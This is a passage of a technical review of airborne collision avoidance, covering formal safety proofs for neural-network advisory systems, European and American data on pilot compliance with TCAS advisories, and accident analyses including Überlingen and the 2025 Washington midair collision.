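| HorizontalCAS, retrained networks | Turns at up to 1 degree per second | Turns at up to 0.2 degrees per second at 185 ft/s |

In both HorizontalCAS proofs, the ownship flies at exactly 200 ft/s, slightly faster than the intruder. When Julian and Kochenderfer gave both aircraft the same speed, they could not prove safety. The original networks kept the aircraft at least 1,046 ft apart, but the proof failed when the turn limits were relaxed even slightly. The proof for the retrained networks holds under looser limits because those networks alert earlier and more often. For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer removed the intruder's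 vertical rate from the networks' inputs, so those networks cannot detect that an intruder is climbing.

The limits on the intruder are narrower in the proofs than in the table because a proof fails if even one near mid-air collision (NMAC) is possible. The table balances the risk of an NMAC against unnecessary alerts, so its design allows a very small chance of an NMAC.

The safety proof also depends on how the ownship's pilot responds. VerticalCAS remained safe when the ownship's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s², but not by 6 ft/s². With a three-second pilot delay, NMACs became possible because the system kept reversing its advice before the pilot had acted on it. Adding a rule against second reversals, like the one in ACAS X, restored the proof.

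*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reached a less favourable result for larger VerticalCAS networks, also with a level intruder. It analysed each previous advisory separately and proved the networks safe for only two of eight, "do not climb" and "do not descend". In one failure, the ownship had been told to climb, the network reversed this to a descent, and an NMAC followed six seconds later. When the intruder was not level, the analysis also found failures for "do not climb" and "do not descend".

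This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which used different networks and different starting situations. Julian and Kochenderfer start far from the intruder and follow only the situations that the network's advice can lead to. Teuber and colleagues start from any situation in which a safe advisory still exists, including some that the network's advice might never lead to. Their test is more relevant to non-compliance, since a crew that ignores the first few advisories can bring the aircraft into such a situation.

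### How the danger area grows

A proof has to cover every position the intruder might reach, and the range of positions grows quickly if the proof allows it to turn. The table shows how far the HorizontalCAS intruder, flying at 185 ft/s, could move to either side of its original course.

| Turn limit | After 10 seconds | After 30 seconds | After 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees per second | 0 ft | 0 ft | 0 ft |
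| 0.2 degrees per second | 32 ft | 290 ft | 1,160 ft |
| 1 degree per second | 160 ft | 1,420 ft | 5,300 ft |
| 3 degrees per second | 470 ft | 3,530 ft | 9,080 ft |

The retrained networks are proved safe only for the row with a turn rate of 0.2 degrees per second. A 90-degree turn takes seven and a half minutes at that rate, compared with 30 seconds at the ordinary rate of 3 degrees per second.

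Vertical acceleration has a similar effect. An intruder that accelerates vertically at a rate c can move ½ct² from its expected altitude in t seconds. With the 4 ft/s² used to compute the VerticalCAS table, that is 200 ft after 10 seconds and 800 ft after 20. A standard climb at 1,500 ft per minute, begun after a five-second delay, gains about 340 ft in 20 seconds. No single such climb can clear every altitude the intruder might reach, so a proof has to rely on the ownship responding as the intruder moves.

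Even if the ownship responds, a more agile intruder can still reach it. Suppose the intruder can accelerate vertically at 10 ft/s² and the ownship at 8 ft/s², and they start 400 ft apart with the same vertical rate. The intruder can match whatever the ownship does and use the remaining 2 ft/s² to close the gap in 20 seconds. In the horizontal plane, an intruder that is 10 ft/s faster and starts 5,000 ft behind comes within 500 ft of a fleeing ownship in seven and a half minutes. Turning away does not help if the intruder can turn at least as tightly. Hardly any pilot would do this on purpose, but a proof that places no limits on the intruder would have to cover it. Such a proof is therefore impossible for any avoidance system if the ownship is slower or less agile than the intruder.

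### Guarantees with conditions

The remedy is to state a limit on the intruder's movement and prove safety within it. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) does this by treating the encounter as a game. The intruder may change its vertical acceleration as often as it likes, up to a maximum c, and the ownship must have a strategy that avoids an NMAC whatever the intruder does within that limit. The proofs cover ACAS X advisories and do not involve neural networks.

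Let a be the acceleration with which a pilot would normally follow an advisory, about a quarter of gravity. The ownship's winning strategy is to accelerate at a + c until it is separating from the intruder at the advised rate, and then to keep compensating for the intruder's acceleration. Even if the intruder accelerates the same way at c, the ownship still gains on it at a. This requires

a_max ≥ a + c

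where a_max is the most the ownship can do. If c is an eighth of gravity, the ownship needs three-eighths, half as much again as a normal response. The model limits the intruder's acceleration but not its climb rate, so it also presumes that the ownship can keep up with an intruder that goes on accelerating. A light aircraft near its maximum climb rate could not.

Cleaveland and colleagues also analyse an intruder that may vary the horizontal closing speed between zero and a stated maximum, but may not turn round and chase the ownship.

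The result guarantees that no NMAC will happen if the encounter starts in a safe region, the ownship carries out the strategy, and the intruder stays within its limits. The shared geometric criterion proposed by NASA researchers gives the same kind of conditional guarantee.

Non-compliance voids such a guarantee only if the intruder exceeds the stated limits. If the limit c is an eighth of gravity, a crew that responds to a climb advisory by accelerating downward at a quarter of gravity breaks the condition. The aircraft may still miss each other, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

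A proof that assumes the intruder flies level or straight doesn't cover an intruder that obeys a climb advisory, even though the climb may well make the encounter safer. The VerticalCAS proof therefore covers an intruder whose crew ignores the advisory and stays level, but not one whose crew complies.

The ownship can set the limit c by assuming the worst case, agreeing a value with the intruder, or announcing one as a requirement. It can also start with a lower estimate and change strategy if the intruder exceeds it. This permits gentler manoeuvres but depends on detecting in time that the intruder has exceeded the estimate. ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so some of the warning time will have passed before this is clear.

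*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield for learned controllers that overrides any action outside a set proved safe. The set depends on bounds for quantities that are unknown at first, and it grows as observations tighten those bounds. In the paper's ACAS X example, the intruder's path is unknown but its acceleration is capped, and the ownship uses radio calls and the observed path to infer whether the intruder is complying. The safety guarantee is probabilistic because noisy observations can produce a wrong bound.

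### Pursuing intruders and pairs of networks

Recent work allows for an intruder that pursues the ownship. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, train a neural network to identify the danger zone, meaning every situation from which a worst-case intruder could force a collision. They prove that the network's danger zone, enlarged by a safety margin, contains the whole true danger zone if the network's error stays below a certain bound everywhere. But they can check the error only at a finite number of points, so for a trained network the bound is an estimate. In their two-aircraft test, both aircraft have a maximum turn rate. The method labelled fewer dangerous situations as safe in their tests than two earlier neural methods did.

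*Certified Approximation of Probabilistic Reachable Sets via Parabolic Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs Equations* (2026) uses the same two-aircraft problem with random disturbances. Both aircraft have the same speed and maximum turn rate, and the calculation covers a period too short for either to turn more than about 115 degrees.

This kind of analysis can show whether the ownship has any way to escape, but not whether a particular learned separation policy would take it. However, Givens and colleagues use their network as a filter that overrides unsafe commands.

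Proofs for two interacting networks are much less developed. Clavière and colleagues expected their method to need only slight changes to cover several aircraft with neural controllers, but left this to future work. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) analyses a version of VerticalCAS in which two aircraft both make decisions. It looks for strategies that neither aircraft would gain by abandoning, rather than proving that two given policies are safe together. The number of situations it had to consider rose from 100 with a horizon of two time steps to 836 with three and 6,997 with four. At that rate, ten more steps would multiply the number by more than a billion.

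No published proof seems to cover two separately trained separation policies that react to each other. Such a proof would apply only to those two sets of weights, so either company could invalidate it with a software update. A proof that assumes only a limit on how the intruder may move would cover any policy that stays within that limit, including later versions. However, the ownship would need larger margins and enough agility to counter the worst move within the limit.

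## Radar records and surveys of how pilots respond to advisories

An avoidance system should rely less on the other aircraft the more often crews ignore their advisories. By Asmar's figures, a table that expects the intruder to cooperate becomes the worse choice once one crew fails to respond in more than about 4% of encounters. Published estimates of how often crews fail to respond correctly range from 1% to 62%, mostly because researchers count different things as failures.

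### A year of advisories over Europe

The highest estimate comes from a EUROCONTROL radar study that first appeared in October 2020. The corrected results are in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), where "RA" stands for resolution advisory. The study used 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours.

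When TCAS issues an advisory, the aircraft's transponder can report it each time a ground radar interrogates the transponder, so Michalski and Drozdowski did not have to infer from flight paths whether a crew had received one. They discarded corrupted reports and any that appeared in only one radar update, then kept each crew's first advisory if it lasted at least 8 seconds. This left 1,176 advisories, of which they could assess 1,032. Nearly all the rest told crews to avoid certain vertical rates, and the radar messages did not include the limits.

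The scoring follows IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*, guidance that the airline association wrote with EUROCONTROL. It compares the aircraft's vertical rate 8 seconds after the advisory with the rate the crew should have reached. Drozdowski (2020), in *TCAS pilot compliance assessment based on radar data*, gives the limits for a climb advisory, where the target is 1,500 to 2,000 ft per minute:

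- Opposite: the aircraft is descending.
- Too weak: it is climbing at less than 1,200 ft per minute.
- Followed: it is climbing at 1,200 to 2,200 ft per minute.
- Excessive: it is climbing faster than that.

The table shows the results after 8 seconds and, for advisories that lasted long enough, after 12. Excessive responses make up the remainder.

| First advisory | Followed, 8 s | Too weak, 8 s | Opposite, 8 s | Followed, 12 s | Too weak, 12 s | Opposite, 12 s |
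|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 22% | 57% | 18% | 21% | 55% | 16% |
| Descend | 25% | 65% | 6% | 31% | 60% | 6% |
| Level off | 43% | 11% | 42% | 63% | 6% | 19% |
| All | 38% | 24% | 34% | 55% | 17% | 17% |

Almost all the improvement between 8 and 12 seconds came from level-off advisories, which tell the crew to reduce the vertical rate to zero. Climb advisories showed no improvement, but the two checks did not cover the same set of them. Of the 148 climb advisories, 57 ended before the 12-second check, and some of those may have ended early because the crew responded well.

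### Why a third of crews seemed to go the wrong way

This method can classify a crew's response as opposite because of the direction in which the aircraft was already flying. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 2,000 ft per minute when the crew receives a climb advisory. If the crew responds exactly as the standard pilot model assumes, the aircraft is still descending at about 550 ft per minute after 8 seconds, so the response counts as opposite. After 12 seconds, the aircraft is climbing at nearly 1,400 ft per minute, so the advisory counts as followed.

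After experts raised this problem, EUROCONTROL added a second method, which scores the change in vertical rate since the advisory. It allows for the standard pilot's delay and acceleration and for an error of 300 ft per minute. The next table shows the results of both methods for the same 1,029 climb, descend and level-off advisories after 8 seconds.

| Response | Scored by rate reached | Scored by change in rate |
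|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| None | No such class | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

The first method found 315 opposite responses to level-off advisories, and the second found one. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an article on the first edition, had described such crews as increasing their vertical rate instead of reducing it. The second method indicates that nearly all of them were reducing it but had not yet finished.

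A slow response to a level-off advisory is often harmless. TCAS typically issues one when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude, where the crew already plans to level off, and another aircraft is flying 1,000 ft beyond that altitude. In one case that counted as an opposite response, the crew complied more than 20 seconds late and the aircraft still passed 952 ft apart vertically.

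Climb and descend advisories leave less room for error. Michalski and Drozdowski looked at encounters in which the aircraft passed within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 ft vertically after a single advisory. Under the first scoring method, the vertical gap averaged 454 ft in the five encounters where the crew followed a climb or descend advisory, and 226 ft in the ten where the crew did the opposite. The samples are tiny, but the difference is in the expected direction.

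The second method also has a weakness, because it counts a crew that keeps descending after a climb advisory as not responding. Of the 63 crews counted as not responding to a climb or descend advisory, 30 were already moving in the advised direction, 24 were level and 9 were moving the other way. Adding those 9 to the 9 opposite responses gives 18 out of 270, so about 7% of crews either changed their vertical rate against the advisory or kept moving against it. That is probably a better guide to how often intruders move against their advisories than either 34% or 1%.

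### What radar leaves out

The European radar system updates each track every 4 seconds, and the advisory reports carry no time stamp. Drozdowski and Michalski note that the 8-second check may therefore come as late as 11 seconds after the advisory. This delay would give crews more time to respond, so it does not explain the low scores.

Altitude rounding also makes the vertical rate uncertain. If an aircraft reports altitude in 25-ft steps, a single step between two updates looks like a change of 375 ft per minute. With 100-ft steps, it looks like 1,500 ft per minute. Tracking software smooths out these jumps, but the smoothed rate lags behind a real manoeuvre. A response near the 1,200 ft per minute limit could easily be misclassified.

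Radar also cannot show why a crew acted as it did: it may have had the other aircraft in sight, received a stall warning or misunderstood the display. Flight recorders would give more precise data, but airlines usually keep their own analyses private. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a reference page last updated in March 2025, still gives the same figures and says that airborne data may be needed to choose between the two methods.

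In 14 days of recordings, TCAS was not operating on 1.4% of airline flights. On another 0.6%, it was in a mode that warns of traffic but issues no advisories. Other aircraft treat aircraft in this mode as if they had no TCAS.

### What pilots reported

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) describes an online survey, run with IATA and answered by 3,800 pilots. Of the 1,321 pilots who said how many advisories they had received in the past five years, 194 (14.7%) had failed to follow at least one precisely. Because some pilots had received several, EUROCONTROL estimates that crews did not follow about 11% of advisories.

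EUROCONTROL's leaflet *TCAS RA not followed* shortens this to "15% of RAs not followed" and 6% opposite responses. The 6% is also easy to misread, because it represents 8 of the 139 pilots who described what they did when they failed to follow an advisory. If 11% of advisories were not followed and 6% of those responses were opposite, pilots reported flying the opposite of about 0.6% of all advisories.

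Of the 131 pilots who answered that question, 45% said they had seen the other aircraft or were avoiding it by eye, the most common reason. Another 15% said the advisory ended before they could respond, and 11% were close to the ground. Four pilots did not follow the advisory because they had heard on the radio that the other crew was reacting. They were relying on the other aircraft's manoeuvre, much as a policy trained with copies of itself does.

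EUROCONTROL considers that up to 38% of the failures may have been legitimate, for example because of nearby terrain or a parallel approach. Even then, the other aircraft still meets an intruder that is not flying as its messages indicated.

The survey's 11% and the radar study's 62% measure different things. A pilot who climbs at 900 ft per minute instead of 1,500 may remember following the advisory, but the radar study counts that climb as too weak. The survey also relied on pilots remembering events from up to five years earlier and admitting to breaking a rule. Mild advisories may be easier to forget, since level-offs and the older advisory they replaced made up 28% of the followed advisories that pilots described, compared with 65% of those on radar.

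Pilots' sightings of the other aircraft are also unlikely to explain all the poor responses in the radar records. In the survey, 46% of the advisories that pilots did not follow came below 3,000 ft, compared with 13% of those they followed. But Michalski and Drozdowski found poor responses at high altitude too, where crews are less likely to spot another aircraft in time.

The sources agree better on deliberate wrong-way responses, except for the first radar method, which gives 34%. The survey implies 0.6%, the second radar method gives 1%, and an analysis of European data from 2011, cited by EUROCONTROL, found 3%.

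### American data and a model of who responds

In *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2017) used 80,955 encounters that radars around large American airports recorded between 2008 and 2016. Each encounter began with a climb or descend advisory, and none included a reversal. They counted a crew as responding if the aircraft reached at least 400 ft per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds.

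By that measure, 56% of crews responded. Excluding approaches to parallel runways, the figure was 62% (58% for climb advisories and 69% for descend advisories). The European figure for the same two types of advisory is 24% by the first method and 73% by the second, if weak and excessive responses count. The response rate therefore depends more on how a response is defined than on whether the data are American or European. American rules also let crews decline an advisory if they have definitely seen the intruder and can stay safely clear.

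Londner and Moss then fitted a Bayesian network, a statistical model that represents which variables directly affect the probability of others. Five variables determined the probability of a response:

- whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's vertical direction
- whether the aircraft were approaching parallel runways
- whether the advisory was to climb or descend
- the horizontal distance to the intruder
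- the ownship's vertical rate

The first two factors mattered most. When an advisory reversed their direction, 7% of crews on parallel approaches responded, compared with 47% of crews elsewhere. Almost all the advisories on parallel approaches told a descending crew to climb. Complying would have meant abandoning the landing, often with the other aircraft in plain view.

The scoring probably exaggerates part of this pattern. Away from parallel approaches, the model's highest probability, 99.9%, is for a descend advisory when the aircraft is already descending at about 500 ft per minute. A crew already descending at that rate passes the 400 ft per minute test without responding to the advisory.

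Londner and Moss used the model mainly in simulations of nearly 4 million dangerous encounters. They compared four assumptions about pilots: every crew responds, 86% respond regardless of the encounter, 66% respond to climb and descend advisories, or the probability of a response depends on the encounter. The estimated collision risk rose with each successive assumption, because crews were less likely to respond in the encounters that were most dangerous without TCAS.

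An invented example shows why the average response rate misleads. Two kinds of encounter are equally common, but without a system, one produces 100 NMACs and the other 20. If crews respond in 40% of the first kind and 90% of the second, and every response prevents the NMAC, 60 + 2 = 62 NMACs remain. A simulator that applies the average response rate of 65% to both kinds predicts only 42.

### Autopilots that fly the advisory

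On many Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the advisory. According to EUROCONTROL, the autopilot adopts the advised vertical rate plus 200 ft per minute, or levels off if the advisory is to level off. If the autopilot is off, the pilot can follow the same guidance on the display. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint notice from the international associations of controllers and pilots, advises crews with this function to leave the autopilot connected and monitor the manoeuvre.

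Automatic responses made TCAS safer in the European simulations published by the SESAR Joint Undertaking, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much they improve compliance in service. Airbus promotes them in an article as a remedy for poor compliance but gives no before-and-after figures.

By the second method, crews in the European radar data followed 29% of 76 climb and descend advisories on the Airbus A320 family and 36% of 39 on the Boeing 737-800 and 737-900. If autopilots had flown most of the Airbus advisories, that share should have been much higher. But the study did not record which aircraft could fly advisories on autopilot or whether the autopilot was on, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well this function works. An airline could test this by comparing flight-recorder data from the same aircraft type with and without the function.

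### What this means for simulated traffic

Aziz and Wei's simulated aircraft carry out every command immediately. A simulation of crewed aircraft would need to include late, weak and missing responses. The European data suggest that crews who do not respond at first usually continue not to respond. Of the 63 crews that had not responded to a climb or descend advisory after 8 seconds, 41 still had an advisory 4 seconds later, and only one of those 41 had begun to respond. Some of the other 22 may have responded just before their advisory ended.

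Dropping each instruction independently would therefore imitate an unresponsive crew poorly. If a simulator sends an instruction every second and drops 25% of them, a crew misses four in a row only 0.4% of the time. A more realistic simulator would decide at the start of the encounter whether the crew responds at all, and would make a response less likely when the instruction reverses the aircraft's direction.

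The data also give a rough threshold for choosing between a shared plan and a solo plan. By the second method, 23% of crews did not respond to a climb or descend advisory. At that rate, the ownship should make the whole manoeuvre itself unless the extra penalty for doing so exceeds about 23% of the penalty for a failure. This threshold may be too low, because another 39% of crews responded too weakly and may not have done their full share.

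The published results do not include how often both crews fail to follow their advisories in the same encounter, which can account for most of the total risk. Michalski and Drozdowski recorded 172 encounters in which both crews received an advisory, so their data could provide a first estimate.

None of these rates carries over directly to drones. Compliance varies even among crewed aircraft. By the second method, airline crews followed 59% of advisories and business-jet crews 40%. A drone that flies its own advisories has no pilot who might trust his eyes over the advisory. It can still fail to comply because of a software fault, a lost link or poor climb performance, and pilot data don't measure how often these happen.

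Controllers' instructions also differ from advisories in that they are routine, usually come minutes before any danger, and must be read back by the pilot. A pilot who cannot comply can say so while there is still time to move another aircraft. An advisory is rare and takes the crew by surprise. Drozdowski and Michalski counted one per 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year would receive one about every nine years. Pilots may well comply more often with controllers' instructions than with advisories, but a learned tool for controllers would need its own measurements, including how long pilots take to start a turn or change speed.

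## Accidents and near misses in which coordination failed

Accident investigators can often determine why a crew ignored an advisory because they have flight data, radio calls and cockpit audio. Their reports cannot show how often such failures happen, since they cover only encounters that went badly wrong. None of the aircraft in the cases from Germany, Japan and Washington carried a learned agent, so any lessons apply to such agents only by analogy.

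### Überlingen, second by second

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a DHL cargo Boeing 757 to Brussels. Both were level at about 36,000 ft near Überlingen in southern Germany, on paths that crossed at a right angle. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute before they collided.

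| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both TCAS units warn of traffic. The aircraft are 9.9 nautical miles apart. |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly by 1,000 ft. |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts to descend. In the same second, its TCAS advises a climb and the Boeing's advises a descent. |
| 34 | The Boeing's crew switches off the autopilot and starts down. |
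| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev. |
| 22 | The Boeing's TCAS strengthens its advisory to "increase descent". |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent by radio, but the controller does not hear it. |
| 8 | The Tupolev's TCAS strengthens its advisory to "increase climb". |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 ft. |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

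The coordination messages had worked. The Boeing was about 50 ft lower than the Tupolev, so TCAS advised the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb. The memory recovered from the Tupolev's TCAS computer shows "climb" for its own aircraft and "descend" for the Boeing until the impact. When EUROCONTROL specialists simulated the encounter, the aircraft separated safely if both crews followed these advisories. In the actual encounter, both aircraft descended about 1,100 ft in 36 seconds.

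The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend on the controller's instruction when TCAS advised a climb. A copilot with no duties on that flight pointed this out, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. Six seconds after the advisory, the pilot flying pulled back on the control column and the descent stopped getting steeper. The controller then repeated his instruction, and the pilot pushed forward again.

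The controller could not see the advisories. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds and did not show the Boeing's descent until 8 seconds before the collision. The Boeing's radio report overlapped with a call from a third aircraft, which he was handling from another workstation. He was alone on duty, and maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict and tried to phone him eleven times.

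### Which instruction comes first

The Boeing's crew had learned to prioritize TCAS over the controller, and the Tupolev's crew had learned the opposite. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the FAA's study of the accident, reports the investigators' view that both crews acted as they had been trained. Each crew could have followed either rule, which gives four combinations, and only the one that occurred leads to a collision.

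| | Boeing obeys TCAS | Boeing obeys the controller |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev obeys TCAS** | Tupolev climbs, Boeing descends: safe | Tupolev climbs, Boeing stays level: safe |
| **Tupolev obeys the controller** | Both descend: collision | Tupolev descends, Boeing stays level: safe |

The BFU confirms that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The top right-hand case is based on an estimate that a standard climb begun five seconds after the advisory would have taken the Tupolev more than 700 ft above a Boeing in level flight.

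As with the east-up and west-up conventions, either rule is safe if everyone follows it. A regulator can settle the matter by choosing one, but in 2002 the rules were unclear. Documents from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) left room for the pilot's judgement. The Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions as the most important tool for avoiding collisions, but also prohibited any manoeuvre against an advisory. ICAO then strengthened its procedures. From November 2003, crews were to follow their advisories and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

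A learned separation agent could recreate this conflict because it would do the controller's job. It is supposed to act well before TCAS does, but it could also be late, like the controller at Überlingen, who spoke only seven seconds before the advisories. An agent limited to speed changes, like Aziz and Wei's, cannot directly contradict a climb advisory. An agent that can order climbs and descents needs a rule against doing so while an advisory is in force.

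An agent on board could read the advisory directly from TCAS. A ground service such as Fremond and colleagues' solver would need to receive it quickly by radio. The BFU recommended sending advisories to controllers automatically, and European radars can now collect them, although this may take several seconds. Even a prompt report would come too late to cancel an order that the aircraft had already begun to follow. An agent that trains in a simulator without TCAS is not exposed during training to the consequences of giving such an order a few seconds before an advisory.

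### Japan in 2001, and other warnings

Seventeen months before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines aircraft almost collided in much the same way. According to the FAA, a controller in Tokyo confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend, an instruction meant for a DC-10 in level flight. The 747 had just started down when its TCAS advised a climb. Its crew kept descending, and the DC-10 also descended, as its own TCAS had advised. The 747 then dived under the DC-10 so abruptly that nine people on the 747 were seriously hurt.

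EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin* (2002) describes what appears to be the same event. The 747's crew could see the DC-10, and the airline's procedures at the time put visual avoidance ahead of an advisory. At the last moment, the DC-10's crew saw that the 747 was at the same altitude and stopped their descent. The 747 reportedly passed 10 metres below. Both crews had changed their plans without telling each other, and the changes happened to be compatible. If the DC-10's crew had also decided to dive, the aircraft might well have collided.

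EUROCONTROL was already preparing a bulletin urging crews to follow their TCAS advisories when the Überlingen collision happened. In another of its cases, a Boeing 737 obeyed a controller and descended against a climb advisory while an ATR 72 turboprop was descending as its own TCAS had advised. Because the 737 was also descending, the ATR's TCAS called for a steeper descent, which brought the ATR into conflict with a third aircraft that had been 2,000 ft below. If the 737 had climbed, it and the ATR would each have needed to move only 300 ft.

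In two further cases, a Boeing 737 received a climb advisory while flying at its maximum certified altitude. One crew decided that it could not climb and descended instead, towards an aircraft that was correctly descending. The second crew climbed only about 100 ft, but this added to the separation from the other aircraft's descent.

A learned agent could make the same mistake as the first crew. If its software removes manoeuvres the aircraft cannot perform and picks the best of those left, it may choose a descent. The coordination message from the other aircraft would prevent this if the agent treated the message as binding even when its preferred manoeuvre was unavailable. The agent's best remaining choice would then be to level off or climb as much as possible.

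### Why TCAS did not reverse at Überlingen

TCAS could have resolved the conflict by swapping the two advisories, so that the Boeing climbed and the Tupolev went on descending. Both aircraft carried version 7, which could already reverse an advisory, but only under these conditions:

- At least 9 seconds have passed since the first advisory.
- At least 4 seconds remain before the predicted collision.
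- The aircraft are already more than 100 ft apart in the new direction.
- The predicted separation is more than 100 ft in the new direction, and larger than in the original one.

The designers included these limits to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots lose trust in TCAS. At Überlingen, the two time limits left 23 seconds in which a reversal was possible. The BFU found that the conditions for a reversal were never met. The two aircraft were descending at similar rates, and 8 seconds before the collision they were still less than 100 ft apart in altitude.

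The Boeing's TCAS strengthened its advisory instead. The Tupolev had started down first and was by now the lower aircraft, so the Boeing's steeper descent brought the two closer together. Descending faster would have made sense if the Tupolev had stayed level. The two units strengthen their advisories independently, which is why the Tupolev's "increase climb" came 14 seconds after the Boeing's "increase descent".

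Engineers had developed a change to the reversal logic before the accident. When EUROCONTROL's specialists simulated the collision again with this change, TCAS reversed the advisories in time to give enough separation, provided that the Boeing's crew complied. Version 7.1, published in 2008, permits additional reversals when one aircraft is in effect chasing the other up or down. The FAA says that Überlingen and the Japanese near miss prompted the change.

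Version 7.1 also changed the wording of the "adjust vertical speed, adjust" advisory to "level off, level off", because pilots who heard the old wording had sometimes increased their vertical rate when they were supposed to reduce it.

Kochenderfer and colleagues point out that the new reversal logic handles the specific situation at Überlingen. They argue that TCAS needs a different design to be robust to the whole range of pilot behaviour, which is part of their case for ACAS X.

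### When a reversal makes things worse

A reversal relies on the intruder continuing to move the wrong way. Suppose the ownship is descending at 1,500 ft per minute, as advised, and an intruder at the same altitude is descending at 1,800 ft per minute against its own climb advisory. If the ownship reverses, its pilot takes three seconds to react, then accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity until it is climbing at 1,500 ft per minute. The table compares reversing with continuing to descend. In the columns for an intruder that climbs, its crew starts obeying the original advisory when the ownship's reversal sounds.

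| Ownship | Intruder keeps descending, 20 s left | Intruder starts to climb, 20 s left | Intruder keeps descending, 10 s left | Intruder starts to climb, 10 s left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses and climbs | 790 ft | 120 ft | 250 ft | 120 ft |
| Keeps descending | 100 ft | 810 ft | 50 ft | 310 ft |

With 20 seconds left, the right choice gives roughly 800 ft of separation and the wrong one about 100 ft. With 10 seconds left, even the right choice gives only 250 to 310 ft. With 4 seconds left, the last moment at which version 7 could reverse, climbing would give about 25 ft of separation from an intruder that keeps descending. Waiting makes it easier to tell what the intruder is doing, but leaves less time to respond.

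TCAS coordinates a reversal between the two aircraft, which reduces the risk that both will climb or both will descend. At Überlingen, a reversal would have changed the Tupolev's advisory from a climb to a descent, which its crew was already flying. A reversal can still be dangerous if a crew has just begun to obey the first advisory when the second one contradicts it. The Tupolev's pilot did pull back on the control column five seconds before the collision.

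According to the recorded data, an observer could have known within eight seconds of the climb advisory that the Tupolev was not complying. The aircraft was nearly level when the advisory came. It was descending at 450 ft per minute four seconds later and at 1,070 ft per minute after eight seconds. A crew may need five seconds to react, so the descent at four seconds is weak evidence of noncompliance, but a crew obeying the advisory would not have let a level aircraft reach the faster rate. The eight-second point was 28 seconds before the collision, just before the earliest moment at which version 7 could have reversed the advisories.

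Between 8 and 10 seconds after the advisory, the Tupolev's recorded descent rate hardly changed, probably because the pilot had briefly pulled back on the control column. An agent using only data from those two seconds might have classified the crew as starting to comply, but by 14 seconds the aircraft was descending at 1,870 ft per minute.

A learned agent would therefore need to track how the intruder has moved since the advisory and know which direction the intruder was told to fly, which the coordination message supplies. Training encounters could include intruders that start the wrong way, hesitate or obey late, so that the agent learns how much evidence it needs before reversing. Without a message that changes the intruder's instructions too, the agent could reverse just after the intruder has done the same.

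The Tupolev also had the lower transponder address, which made it the leader under TCAS's tie-break rule. In Asmar's simulations, an unresponsive crew was more dangerous in the leader than in the follower. A protocol for learned agents could let the follower choose the direction instead once the leader has clearly failed to do what it announced.

### A collision too low for an advisory

On 29 January 2025, a regional jet operated for American Airlines collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter while approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The collision occurred about 278 ft above sea level, where TCAS does not issue resolution advisories.

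The helicopter's crew had taken responsibility for avoiding the jet by eye. Homendy (2026), chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), described the events to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. Two minutes before the collision, the controller described the jet to the helicopter's crew, who said they had it in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually. It was dark, and five aircraft were approaching from the south. About 20 seconds before impact, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but a brief press of a microphone button in the helicopter blocked the words "pass behind that". The crew again said they had the jet in sight.

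The controller was handling 12 aircraft and expected the helicopter to stay clear, because this arrangement had worked many times before. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the helicopter's pilots were wearing night vision goggles, mistakenly believed they could see the traffic, and were flying above the permitted height of their route. A similar arrangement had failed over San Diego in 1978, when an airliner's crew lost sight of a light aircraft they had agreed to avoid and did not tell the controller. The two aircraft collided, killing 144 people.

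The helicopter's crew appears to have thought it was doing what it had promised, unlike a crew that refuses an advisory. A learned agent that receives "traffic in sight" as an input should therefore treat it as a statement of intent and keep checking whether the other aircraft is moving out of the way.

The jet's TCAS worked as designed. It detects other aircraft through their transponder replies, so it did not need the helicopter to broadcast its position by ADS-B. The helicopter had no integrated system to warn its crew of traffic. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) also examines a fault with ADS-B transmissions from helicopters of the Army's 12th Aviation Battalion. Such a fault matters to aircraft that rely on ADS-B to detect traffic, as many learned agents would.

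Close to the ground, TCAS can only warn of traffic. The Überlingen report reproduces the limits from the Tupolev's manual:

- Below 1,450 ft above the ground, TCAS does not issue "increase descent".
- Below 900 ft when descending, or 1,100 ft when climbing, it issues no resolution advisories.
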